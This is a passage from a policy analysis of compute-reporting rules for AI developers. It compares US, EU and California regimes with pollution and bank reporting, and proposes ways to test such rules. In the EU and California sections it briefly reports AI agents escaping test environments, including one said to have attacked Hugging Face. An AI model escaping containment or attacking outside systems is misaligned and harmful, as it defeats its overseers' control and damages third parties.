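Congress may extend such checks through the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that the Act had cleared the last objection to being included in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Location data would help a regulator build a register of clusters, but wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model.

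Recognising training is harder because current chips provide little usage data that an outsider can trust, as Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. The readings normally pass through software that the chip's operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

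This is a good result for such a short recording, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. A regulator would need physical access to data centres and a way to protect its probes from tampering. The method also identifies the kind of work rather than the number of operations, so the regulator would have to combine its results with data on chip-hours to check a reported figure.

Researchers have made more progress on proving how a developer trained a model. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program makes a compact fingerprint of the model after every update and adds it to a signed record. It also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that they produce the stated result. In tests on models of up to two billion parameters, the program made training at most 1.19 times slower and increased memory use by up to 11%.

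Liu and Sharma built the system to make research easier to trust, but a regulator could probably also use its record of updates to check a reported compute figure. The largest model they tested is about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Their practical version also assumes that a developer can't alter a protected program running on its own machines, which is doubtful when the developer has a strong reason to cheat. Even a perfect record of one run would not rule out unreported runs.

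*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes covering everything a cluster does with a device that would record its network traffic for later checking. The device is so far only a schematic design.

The most direct solution would be a chip that counted its own operations and protected the count from tampering. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Ansari points out that engineers designed them for finding faults and that the operator can reach them through the chip's control software. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies had started in April 2026, regulators could have expected to start relying on it between late 2031 and 2034. Any reporting rule that takes effect before then will have to depend mainly on company documents,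 cloud records and inspections.

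## What regulators have done with reports, and what reporting costs

A government can receive an accurate report and still do nothing with it. The United States, the European Union and California have collected information from developers of very large models, but little is public about how officials used it.

### The American survey of 2024

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large dual-use models. According to its Federal Register notice that September, the survey covered the subjects in Biden's order. The answers are confidential.

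Because BIS chose the recipients, it could learn more about developers it already knew but was unlikely to discover new ones. The rule it proposed in September would have required every American company above the thresholds to report, including those BIS had never heard of.

By then BIS had had more than seven months to collect and study the answers. In the notice, it described what such information "will allow" the government to decide, but gave no example of a decision the survey had informed. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a wide range given that it had just surveyed the industry. It cited public research by Epoch AI for its statement that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

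BIS may have known the exact number but been unable to publish it. The notice is therefore only weak evidence that officials neglected the survey, and no evidence that they used it.

Companies never began filing the quarterly reports that BIS proposed, because the rule was not final when Trump revoked Biden's order. Only one survey is available to evaluate, which isn't enough to tell whether regular reports would have reached officials before each new run. Finding out what BIS did with the answers would require looking at congressional testimony, audits and the bureau's own files from 2024 and 2025.

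### What is public about European notices

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that the AI Office had received information from providers since their duties began in August 2025, and had held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing risks. Officials preferred these talks to using formal powers and planned to continue or intensify them. They did not report how many notices the AI Office had received, how many came late, or how many models it had found itself.

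Article 52, as published on the European Commission's website, also requires a public list of models with systemic risk. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, 16 months after the duty took effect. Outsiders could compare such a list with Epoch AI's to find models that public sources had missed. The comparison could also identify developers that may have failed to notify the Commission, because their models would appear only on Epoch AI's list.

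In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The official was talking about the rules for general-purpose models as a whole, so providers may have been more willing to submit compute notices. But if the larger providers also held back on those, the notices would cover far fewer of the models above the threshold, because those providers train most of them.

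According to an internal document from early 2026, the Commission gave lower priority to further rules on when it should itself designate a model as posing systemic risk (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). The Commission could still designate a model using the criteria in an annex to the AI Act, but without further rules developers have less idea of when it would.

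### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. The better date is 24 August, which Mätzler, who represents model providers, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because it falls after Euractiv's report. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend and that Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted.

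The requests covered safety and copyright. The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. It wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

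The Commission has not named the recipients. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but none of the three immediately answered when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may have skipped either company. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

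None of the questions described in these accounts concerned training compute. The AI Office asked for information that a compute notice does not contain, so the requests are not evidence that developers had failed to send notices or had sent false ones. But they suggest that after a year of notices and talks, the AI Office still lacked basic facts about how some leading developers guarded their models. It may also have wanted answers on the record, since the Commission can fine a company for a misleading reply to a formal request.

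The requests are also the best public evidence that officials have used compute notices. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore have had a list of these providers, most likely drawn from the notices. But it could have found most of the same names in public estimates, so the notices may have added little.

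The training-data summaries give a rough idea of how companies treat a disclosure duty before anyone enforces it. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing. If those 59 were all the summaries that companies owed, a third were missing a year after the duty began. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lab noted that a single summary might lawfully cover both. Outsiders could make this count because the summaries are public, but nobody outside the Commission can count missing compute notices in the same way.

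A series of security incidents preceded the requests. In mid-July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. But Euractiv links to one of its earlier stories, whose web address suggests that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the blog post came first. Either way, the AI Office could have learned from a compute notice that the models were coming, but not that an agent would escape.

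OpenAI may not have owed a compute notice for those models. 虎嗅网 published a legal analysis arguing that most duties under the AI Act begin when a developer places a model on the market, so they may not apply to a model in internal testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as Arab 48 reported in October. The duty to notify in advance supports Virkkunen's view for models that a developer intends to release, but much less for models that it intends to keep for itself.

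By October, the Commission was reviewing the replies. Under the procedure Euractiv describes, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. The BIS proposal, by contrast, would have let officials ask more questions but not make a company change a model.

### California's first year

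Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers file reports about incidents and risks, not training runs. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the largest also send it summaries of risks from internal use every three months. These large developers may specify another "reasonable schedule" for the summaries, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes, so some may report less often than others.

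The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. It is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, and its summary contains no count of filings. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims.

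They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list how to triage incident reports among the choices California is making as implementation begins. That choice will strongly affect the use rate, because an office with no good way to sort its reports may read the urgent ones last. One of the 13 writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, so a second assessment by people without such ties would be valuable.

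Critics had expected verification to be the weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The California State Assembly's analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose about managing risk. This makes checking harder because vague statements are difficult to prove false.

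The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Neither the BIS proposal nor Article 52 clearly requires anyone to read the submissions. The public can't yet see the results of the office's reviews, because it will only begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

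On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that go much further than SB 53. Under the recommendations, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also receive more incident reports and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Newsom evidently no longer considers companies' own disclosures sufficient. But the article links the proposals to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and mentions nothing the state learned from SB 53 filings, so the proposals are not evidence that the filings changed a decision.

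Independent testing could create conflicts of interest. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws on AI auditors, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A government could avoid some of this conflict by choosing and paying the auditors who check compute figures.

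### What reporting costs companies

BIS estimated that its proposed rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That would be about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter, if 15 companies had to report, and 1,000 hours each if only five did. At an assumed $200 an hour, the industry would spend $1 million a year.

| Companies reporting | Hours per company per year | Cost per company at $200 an hour | Share of a $50 million training run |
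|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $67,000 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 500 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $200,000 | 0.4% |

The estimate is not very reliable. BIS did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours or divide them between the first email and the detailed answers, and its range for the number of companies that would report included zero. Even if the true burden were five times as high, though, it would cost each of 15 companies only about $333,000 a year. The proposal did not require companies to wait for approval before training, so reporting would not have delayed their runs.

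Omaar raised other objections on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, arguing in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and that the rule could hinder innovation by burdening open-source projects.

The objection about missed models is correct, but if the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, the missed models are a reason to add another trigger, not to stop collecting reports on the largest runs. Changing the threshold to meet one of Omaar's two objections would also strengthen the other, because a lower threshold would catch more of the capable small models but cover more open-source projects.

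The burden on open-source projects would have been very small in 2024. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly available models, took well under half as much compute to train as would have triggered a report to BIS.

Omaar's concern could become more serious as training gets cheaper. BIS defined a company to include any organised group, such as a research centre, and it expected the number of covered developers to grow. Volunteers who pooled computing from many places might not know which of them had to file a report. BIS would also have asked who possessed the model weights, which makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. A regulator could drop that question for open models and still require developers to report the training run.

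### Staff to read the reports

BIS did not estimate how many officials it would need. With 15 companies reporting every quarter, it would receive 60 sets of answers a year. If an official needed 40 hours to read each set, ask for clarification and write a summary, the work would take 2,400 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each. The salaries would be a minor expense, but BIS would need people who could recognise an implausible compute estimate or a weak security plan.

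In the EU, most of the work comes after the notice. The figures below assume that the AI Office receives 50 notices in a year, which would fit the "tens of models" that Bertuzzi mentioned. They also assume that checking a notice takes ten hours and that evaluating a model takes four people four weeks.

| Task | Hours for 50 models | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every notice | 500 | 0.3 |
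| Evaluate one model in five | 6,400 | 4 |
| Evaluate every model | 32,000 | 20 |

Evaluating every model would take more than half of the evaluation unit's 36 staff, but one official could easily check all the notices and help choose the models that most need testing. This is a strong argument for reading the notices carefully.

The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and its lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. They can help with difficult cases, but the office still needs staff to follow every notice.

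### The risk of holding secrets in one place

BIS described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A complete set of reports would have shown what each leading American developer planned to train in the next six months, where the clusters were, who held the model weights and how the developer protected those weights. It would also have included test results on dangerous capabilities. A spy who obtained the reports could have compared the developers' defences and targeted the least protected developer.

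The Defense Production Act restricts publication of the answers, but it doesn't stop a hacker or a careless employee from exposing them. BIS had some relevant experience, since it regularly surveys sensitive industries at the request of bodies such as the Department of Defense and NASA, but a file on all the leading AI developers would probably attract more determined thieves than most industry surveys do.

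The simplest protection is to collect less. For early warning, officials need little more than the developer's name, a rough compute estimate, the expected dates and someone to call. They could examine a company's security at its offices without taking copies. The BIS proposal would have required every reporting company to submit much more.

European notices contain less. A thief would learn the compute estimate and how the developer reached it, but not necessarily how to break into the company. A competitor could still benefit from seeing the method, since it may reveal the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which many companies no longer publish.

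### How the three regimes rate

The table applies the earlier criteria to each regime. "Unknown" means that the evidence described here does not settle the point, not that the regime fails the criterion.

| Criterion | US survey, 2024 | EU notices, since August 2025 | California filings, since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited to companies BIS had already identified | Unknown; doubtful for unreleased models | None for training runs |
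| Precision | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Filing rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accuracy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; no systematic checks |
| Lead time | Unknown | Often too short for action before training | None for training runs |
| Use | Unknown | Probably helped to select companies for questions | Unknown; review of incident reports is mandatory |
| Changed decisions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
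| Cost | Unknown; 5,000 hours a year estimated for the later proposal | Unknown | Unknown |

The agencies could resolve several of these unknowns without revealing a company's secrets. The AI Office could publish how many notices it received each year, the median time between a notice and the model's release, and how many notices led to further questions or tests. If only two or three companies report, even a total might reveal a competitor's plans, so an agency might have to delay the figures or combine several years. The EU probably has enough models above its threshold to publish yearly totals safely.

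## What pollution and banking reports show about the effects of reporting

Compute reporting is too new and too secret for anyone to have measured its results. Researchers know more about older reporting rules because they can check what companies told the government against air monitor readings, fuel records and court cases. The closest comparisons are two American pollution registers and the reports banks file about suspicious customers.

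### Checking factories' figures against the air

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers more than 21,000 facilities, according to ProPublica. As with compute reporting, companies supply the figures themselves.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. This alone doesn't prove that the reports were false, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

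They therefore also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of measurements, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who make up or guess numbers tend not to reproduce it. Where the monitor readings followed a declining pattern of this kind, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' reports to do so too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and they concluded that plants were probably not estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test can't identify which plants were wrong, or whether they were lying or just rounding carelessly.

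Self-reported data can become more accurate over time. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to later lead reports and found them more accurate than earlier ones, though they call the result a puzzle in the title.

Companies also make reporting errors that hurt themselves. ProPublica began investigating apparently dangerous emissions in Portland but found that the alarming figure was wrong. The figure was public on EPA's website but had prompted no public outcry or enforcement action, so publishing a figure evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

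Compute figures may also be least reliable where they matter most to the company, such as an estimate just under a threshold. The digit test would be useless for compute. Among 33 models, about ten training totals should begin with a 1, but anything from five to 15 could easily occur by chance, and totals that cluster around a threshold wouldn't follow Benford's law anyway. A regulator with a few dozen developers can instead examine every figure individually, which EPA can hardly do for 21,000 facilities. Cloud records are also better than air monitors in one respect, because they show which customer used the chips. Who pays the auditor matters too, as a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found.

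### Whether publication or measurement changes behaviour

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which EPA started in 2010, resembles a compute-reporting rule more closely. It has a numerical threshold, usually 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and doesn't limit how much a facility may emit. Its main purpose was to inform later climate policy.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied 2,055 power plants between 2004 and 2018. Only some had to report under the programme, but other records gave the emissions of both groups before and after 2010. The study subtracted the change at the non-reporting plants from the change at the reporting plants, to remove influences that affected both. By this estimate, reporting cut the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity by 7%. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions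 of about 4% to 10%.

The same study also found that increases at plants that did not have to report offset some of the improvement. Companies that owned both kinds of plant cut emission rates at those that had to report, while rates at their other plants rose by 25% to 56%. If a company's electricity output stayed the same, a 40% rise at plants responsible for 15% of its emissions would cancel a 7% fall at the rest. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues state that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole.

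Even the 7% is somewhat doubtful. Natural gas became cheap during the period, and reporting plants that had burned coal or oil were more likely than others to switch fuels. Yang and colleagues argue that cheap gas can't explain why a plant just above an arbitrary threshold would switch more readily than one just below it. Their argument would be more convincing if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but their sample ranged from tiny generators to enormous power stations.

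Power plants' emissions were public before 2010 in a less convenient form, so the study measures the effect of making information more prominent. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) examines other industries, where most facilities had never disclosed their emissions. It compares American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been reporting for years under Canadian rules. American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian emissions once the EPA published the data.

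This study is particularly relevant to compute because companies spent two years measuring, and then reporting, their emissions before EPA published any of the data. American facilities began measuring in 2010 and sent their first reports in 2011, which EPA published in January 2012. To find out whether measuring and reporting without publication had changed companies' behaviour, Tomar needed emissions data from before 2010. Nobody had recorded it, so Tomar estimated emissions from carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also produces and which facilities already reported.

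Emissions did not change significantly in 2010 and 2011, then fell by about 11% after publication. The estimate for the private period is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to an 11% rise. Measurement and private reporting could therefore have reduced emissions slightly, but a large reduction looks unlikely. The carbon monoxide method is also rough, since it explained only 42% of the variation in actual emissions when Tomar tested it.

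Tomar thinks publication worked mainly because managers could compare their plants with competitors'. Plants that looked dirtier than their local peers in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures, which were more recent but not yet public, did not predict the cuts. This is good evidence that managers were responding to the published figures. Emissions also fell by about five percentage points more in states whose senators supported climate legislation, so fear of new laws seems to have mattered too. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the public, but Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at plants owned by publicly traded companies and attributed them partly to shareholders.

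Compute reports are mostly like the reports from the private period, since the public sees little of what they contain. It would therefore be unwise to expect developers to behave differently just because they have told a government about a run. Most of the benefit would have to come from what officials do with the information. The private period is also weak evidence against Heim and Koessler's suggestion that having to share test results makes companies test more, though a result showing that a model can help build a weapon would probably worry managers more than an emissions total.

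Publishing compute figures wouldn't necessarily help. A fall in carbon dioxide emissions directly reduces harm, but a fall in training compute may only mean that a developer has found a better algorithm. A company that learned its rival had used three times as much compute might respond by planning a larger run. If a government wanted developers to compare themselves with each other, it would do better to publish something it wanted them to improve, such as how well they protect model weights. It would first have to remove details that could help a thief.

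The power-plant results are a more direct warning. Reported compute could fall because developers had moved their work into runs below the threshold, or into kinds of computing that the rule doesn't count. An evaluator who saw only the reports would mistake this shift for a real reduction.

The future of the greenhouse-gas programme is now in doubt. EPA (2026) states in a fact sheet that it proposed in September 2025 to permanently end the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitter, and that the programme has no material impact on the agency's core work. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency had postponed the next deadline to October 2026 and expected to finalise the repeal by then. Yang and colleagues noted in 2021 that the programme had not led to binding emission limits. Political opposition to climate policy probably explains much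 of the push for repeal, but a reporting scheme is easier to abolish if officials can't name a decision that depended on it.

### How heavy fines can make reports useless

American banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000. They must also file a suspicious activity report whenever they judge that a customer may be laundering money, which means disguising where illegal funds came from or moving funds for an illegal purpose.

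The second kind depends on judgment, and the economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how a government can get too many of these reports. His model has five steps:

1. A bank handles a transfer that has a small chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to examine the transfer. If it does, it sees either a warning sign or an all-clear, and either can be wrong.
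3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it some staff time. A short form can't convey how suspicious the bank really is.
4. Investigators know only whether the bank filed a report, and they decide how hard to look at the transfer.
5. If they uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank that has seen an all-clear will still file a report if

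q × I × F > c,

where q is the chance that the transfer is laundering despite the all-clear, I the chance that investigators would uncover it without a report, F the fine, and c the cost of filing. However small q is, a large enough fine makes it cheaper to report.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's examination is right 90% of the time. The bank will see warning signs on nine of the 10 laundering cases and on 99 of the 990 innocent transfers. If it reports only those 108, about one report in 12 is correct. The other 892 transfers include one laundering case, so q is about 0.11%. If filing a report costs $50 and I is 1%, the bank will report those too once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million, and only one report in 100 will then be correct. If examining a transfer costs $40, the bank won't examine any unless the fine is at least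 about $500,000.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reports that are laundering | Cases uncovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | – | 0.9 |
| $1 million | Reports only warning signs | 108 | 8.3% | 6.7 |
| $5 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 1% | 0.9 |

The last column assumes that investigators divide their effort optimally under Takáts's model. With a $5 million fine, they have a report on every transfer and know no more than if they had none. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". More vigorous investigation has the same effect on the bank as a larger fine, because it raises I. He therefore argues that fines should fall when a government decides that laundering is more harmful and investigates it harder. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing weak ones.

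American data from 1996 to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing defensively, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. The decline in prosecutions may have other causes. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence.

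Italian evidence suggests that pressure on banks doesn't have to end this way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data to study how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Banks filed more reports, especially when the authority intervened after the inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the middle row of the table, where a moderate penalty makes banks look harder without making them report everything.

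### How much investigators use bank reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Government users searched the database about 64 million times. The number of searches doesn't measure how useful the reports were, because a search may find nothing or only confirm what an investigator already knew.

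The tax authority's criminal investigators provide better measures. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one bank report. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report, and most of those began with a suspicious activity report. The first figure can overstate how much the reports helped, because people who commit tax crimes often handle a lot of cash, and banks report large cash transactions automatically. The second is closer to measuring how often reports changed decisions, though it leaves out cases in which a report helped an investigation already under way.

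FinCEN also lists five FBI programmes, including those on financial crime and terrorism. The subjects of their investigations appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. The share that is useful is higher, because hundreds of other agencies use the reports and some may prove useful years later, but most reports probably never contribute to a case.

The people who use the data are much more positive. Of about 1,400 who answered a survey, 91% said they had learned something new from it. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful, since people who find the database valuable are probably more willing to respond. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of this reporting, argues from the same official figures that the reports' value has fallen four years in a row. Both could be right if investigators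 value the database as a whole while the average report becomes less useful.

A compute notice is more like the automatic cash report, because the developer files when a number exceeds a threshold and officials can check that number afterwards. A heavy fine for failing to report therefore shouldn't lead to a large number of unnecessary notices. Some developers just under the threshold might file to be safe, but this would add only a few notices, and those runs may be worth knowing about. Charging a fee for each notice would therefore make little sense. Both kinds of report can be evaded, however. Criminals split large deposits to stay below $10,000, and a developer might similarly divide its work among several cloud providers.

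Over-reporting is more likely when companies have to judge what to report. For example, a developer that fears a penalty under California's incident-reporting requirement might report every minor malfunction and leave the state to find the serious ones. The risk would be greater if cloud providers had to report suspicious customers, because providers have many more customers than there are large AI developers and often can't tell what a customer is doing.

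Companies can also bury information in a small number of very long reports. Takáts cites research showing that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. A developer answering BIS's questions might attach hundreds of pages so that nobody could accuse it of leaving something out. In Takáts's model, however, a report can't convey how worried the sender is, whereas an agency that hears from a few dozen developers can call them and ask.

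## How a regulator can test a reporting rule

Most studies of pollution and bank reports came years after the rules took effect, and researchers had to use whatever data existed. A compute regulator can avoid this by planning its tests before companies have to report. Some tests need only public data and a few weeks' work, so it makes sense to run those first.

### Applying the draft threshold to past models

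A regulator can backtest a draft rule by checking which past models it would have covered. Officials first need a list of models they would have wanted to hear about before release. Experts should compile this list from test results and known incidents, without seeing any compute estimates.

Suppose the experts choose 20 of 60 past models. The figures below are invented.

| Draft threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Of these, on the experts' list | Coverage | Precision |
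|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 40 | 18 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 16 | 11 | 55% | 69% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 100% |

A threshold of 10^25 would be the obvious choice if companies only had to send a short notice, despite the 22 notices officials didn't need. The choice would be harder if crossing the threshold also brought expensive duties.

A threshold chosen to fit a set of models will look good on that set. Officials should therefore choose it using models from, say, 2023 and 2024, and test it on models from 2025. They should also test forecasts of how many notices to expect against data that wasn't used to make them. The forecasting model in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data showed 24. This match is limited evidence of accuracy because the forecasters had set the size of the largest 2024 model to match Epoch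 AI's database. Their forecasts for later years are a better test. For the end of 2026, they forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10^26, which officials can soon compare with the actual numbers.

If developers told officials when they planned, started and released past models, officials could also work out how much warning the rule would have given them. But a backtest can't show how companies would respond to the rule, and it leaves out models that their developers never disclosed. Errors in public compute estimates could also put a model in the wrong row of the table.

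### Running a pilot survey

A pilot can show whether companies understand the questions and how long they take to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2024 survey of AI developers as a pilot for the quarterly reports it proposed in September 2024. It sent the survey 88 days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, within the 90-day deadline, so a government can evidently organise a pilot quickly. Mayer Brown (2024) links the survey to a White House statement in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was already requiring reports.

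According to its Federal Register notice, BIS planned to require later reports of only additions and changes from companies that had completed the survey. The survey could therefore have served as the baseline an evaluator would need, showing what BIS knew before regular reporting began.

The notice contains almost nothing about how the pilot went. BIS did not state how many companies received the survey, how many answered on time, how many hours they spent, or which questions they misunderstood. It changed its definition of a large cluster between the order and the proposal, but did not explain whether the survey answers had prompted the change. It also gave the public 30 days to comment on how often companies should report, but people had to answer without the pilot's results, which could have helped. BIS could have published totals and a list of confusing questions without exposing any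 company's plans.

Even a well-documented pilot tends to make a rule look better than it is, because officials choose companies they already know and read the first set of answers more carefully than they will read later ones. A regulator could partly correct for this by also surveying a random sample of large cloud customers it knows little about, and by repeating the survey at least once before judging the results.

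### Asking companies to calculate the same run

Companies that all intend to comply may still count compute differently. To check for this, a regulator can describe an imaginary training run and ask each company to calculate the run's total compute independently.

Suppose the imaginary model has 200 billion parameters but uses only 30 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer uses another 1.2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic text, three-quarters of which it discards, and 2 × 10^24 for reasoning training. It also uses 3 × 10^23 for a reward model, which does not count under the European Commission's guidelines. The correct total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold.

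| Company | What it did | Its answer (FLOP) | Would it notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Followed the guidelines | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| B | Left out the discarded text | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| C | Included the reward model | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| D | Counted all 200 billion parameters in pre-training | 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

If only company B leaves out the discarded text, the regulator can correct B. If half the companies leave it out, the guidelines are probably unclear, and the regulator should rewrite them before anyone has to file.

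The example should include awkward cases, such as a chip that trains a model in 16-bit numbers while generating text in 8-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can't currently measure a chip's utilisation separately for each job. They suggest using the peak speed for the smallest number format, which may overstate the total. They also consider Meta's published account of training Llama 3 a good example of the documentation a regulator needs, although it lacks a timeline and full details of the training data. A regulator could start from that account and invent the missing details.

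The regulator can use the same exercise to test forecasts by giving the companies only what a developer would know two weeks before training. The exercise can't show whether companies would report honestly, because they have no reason to lie about an imaginary run and know the regulator has the answer.

### Rehearsing the response to an alarming report

Officials can test whether they could use a report by practising with an invented one. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes tabletop exercises, in which small groups work through a realistic scenario under time pressure while an instructor gives them prompts. These exercises require much less preparation than technical simulations and suit managers as well as engineers.

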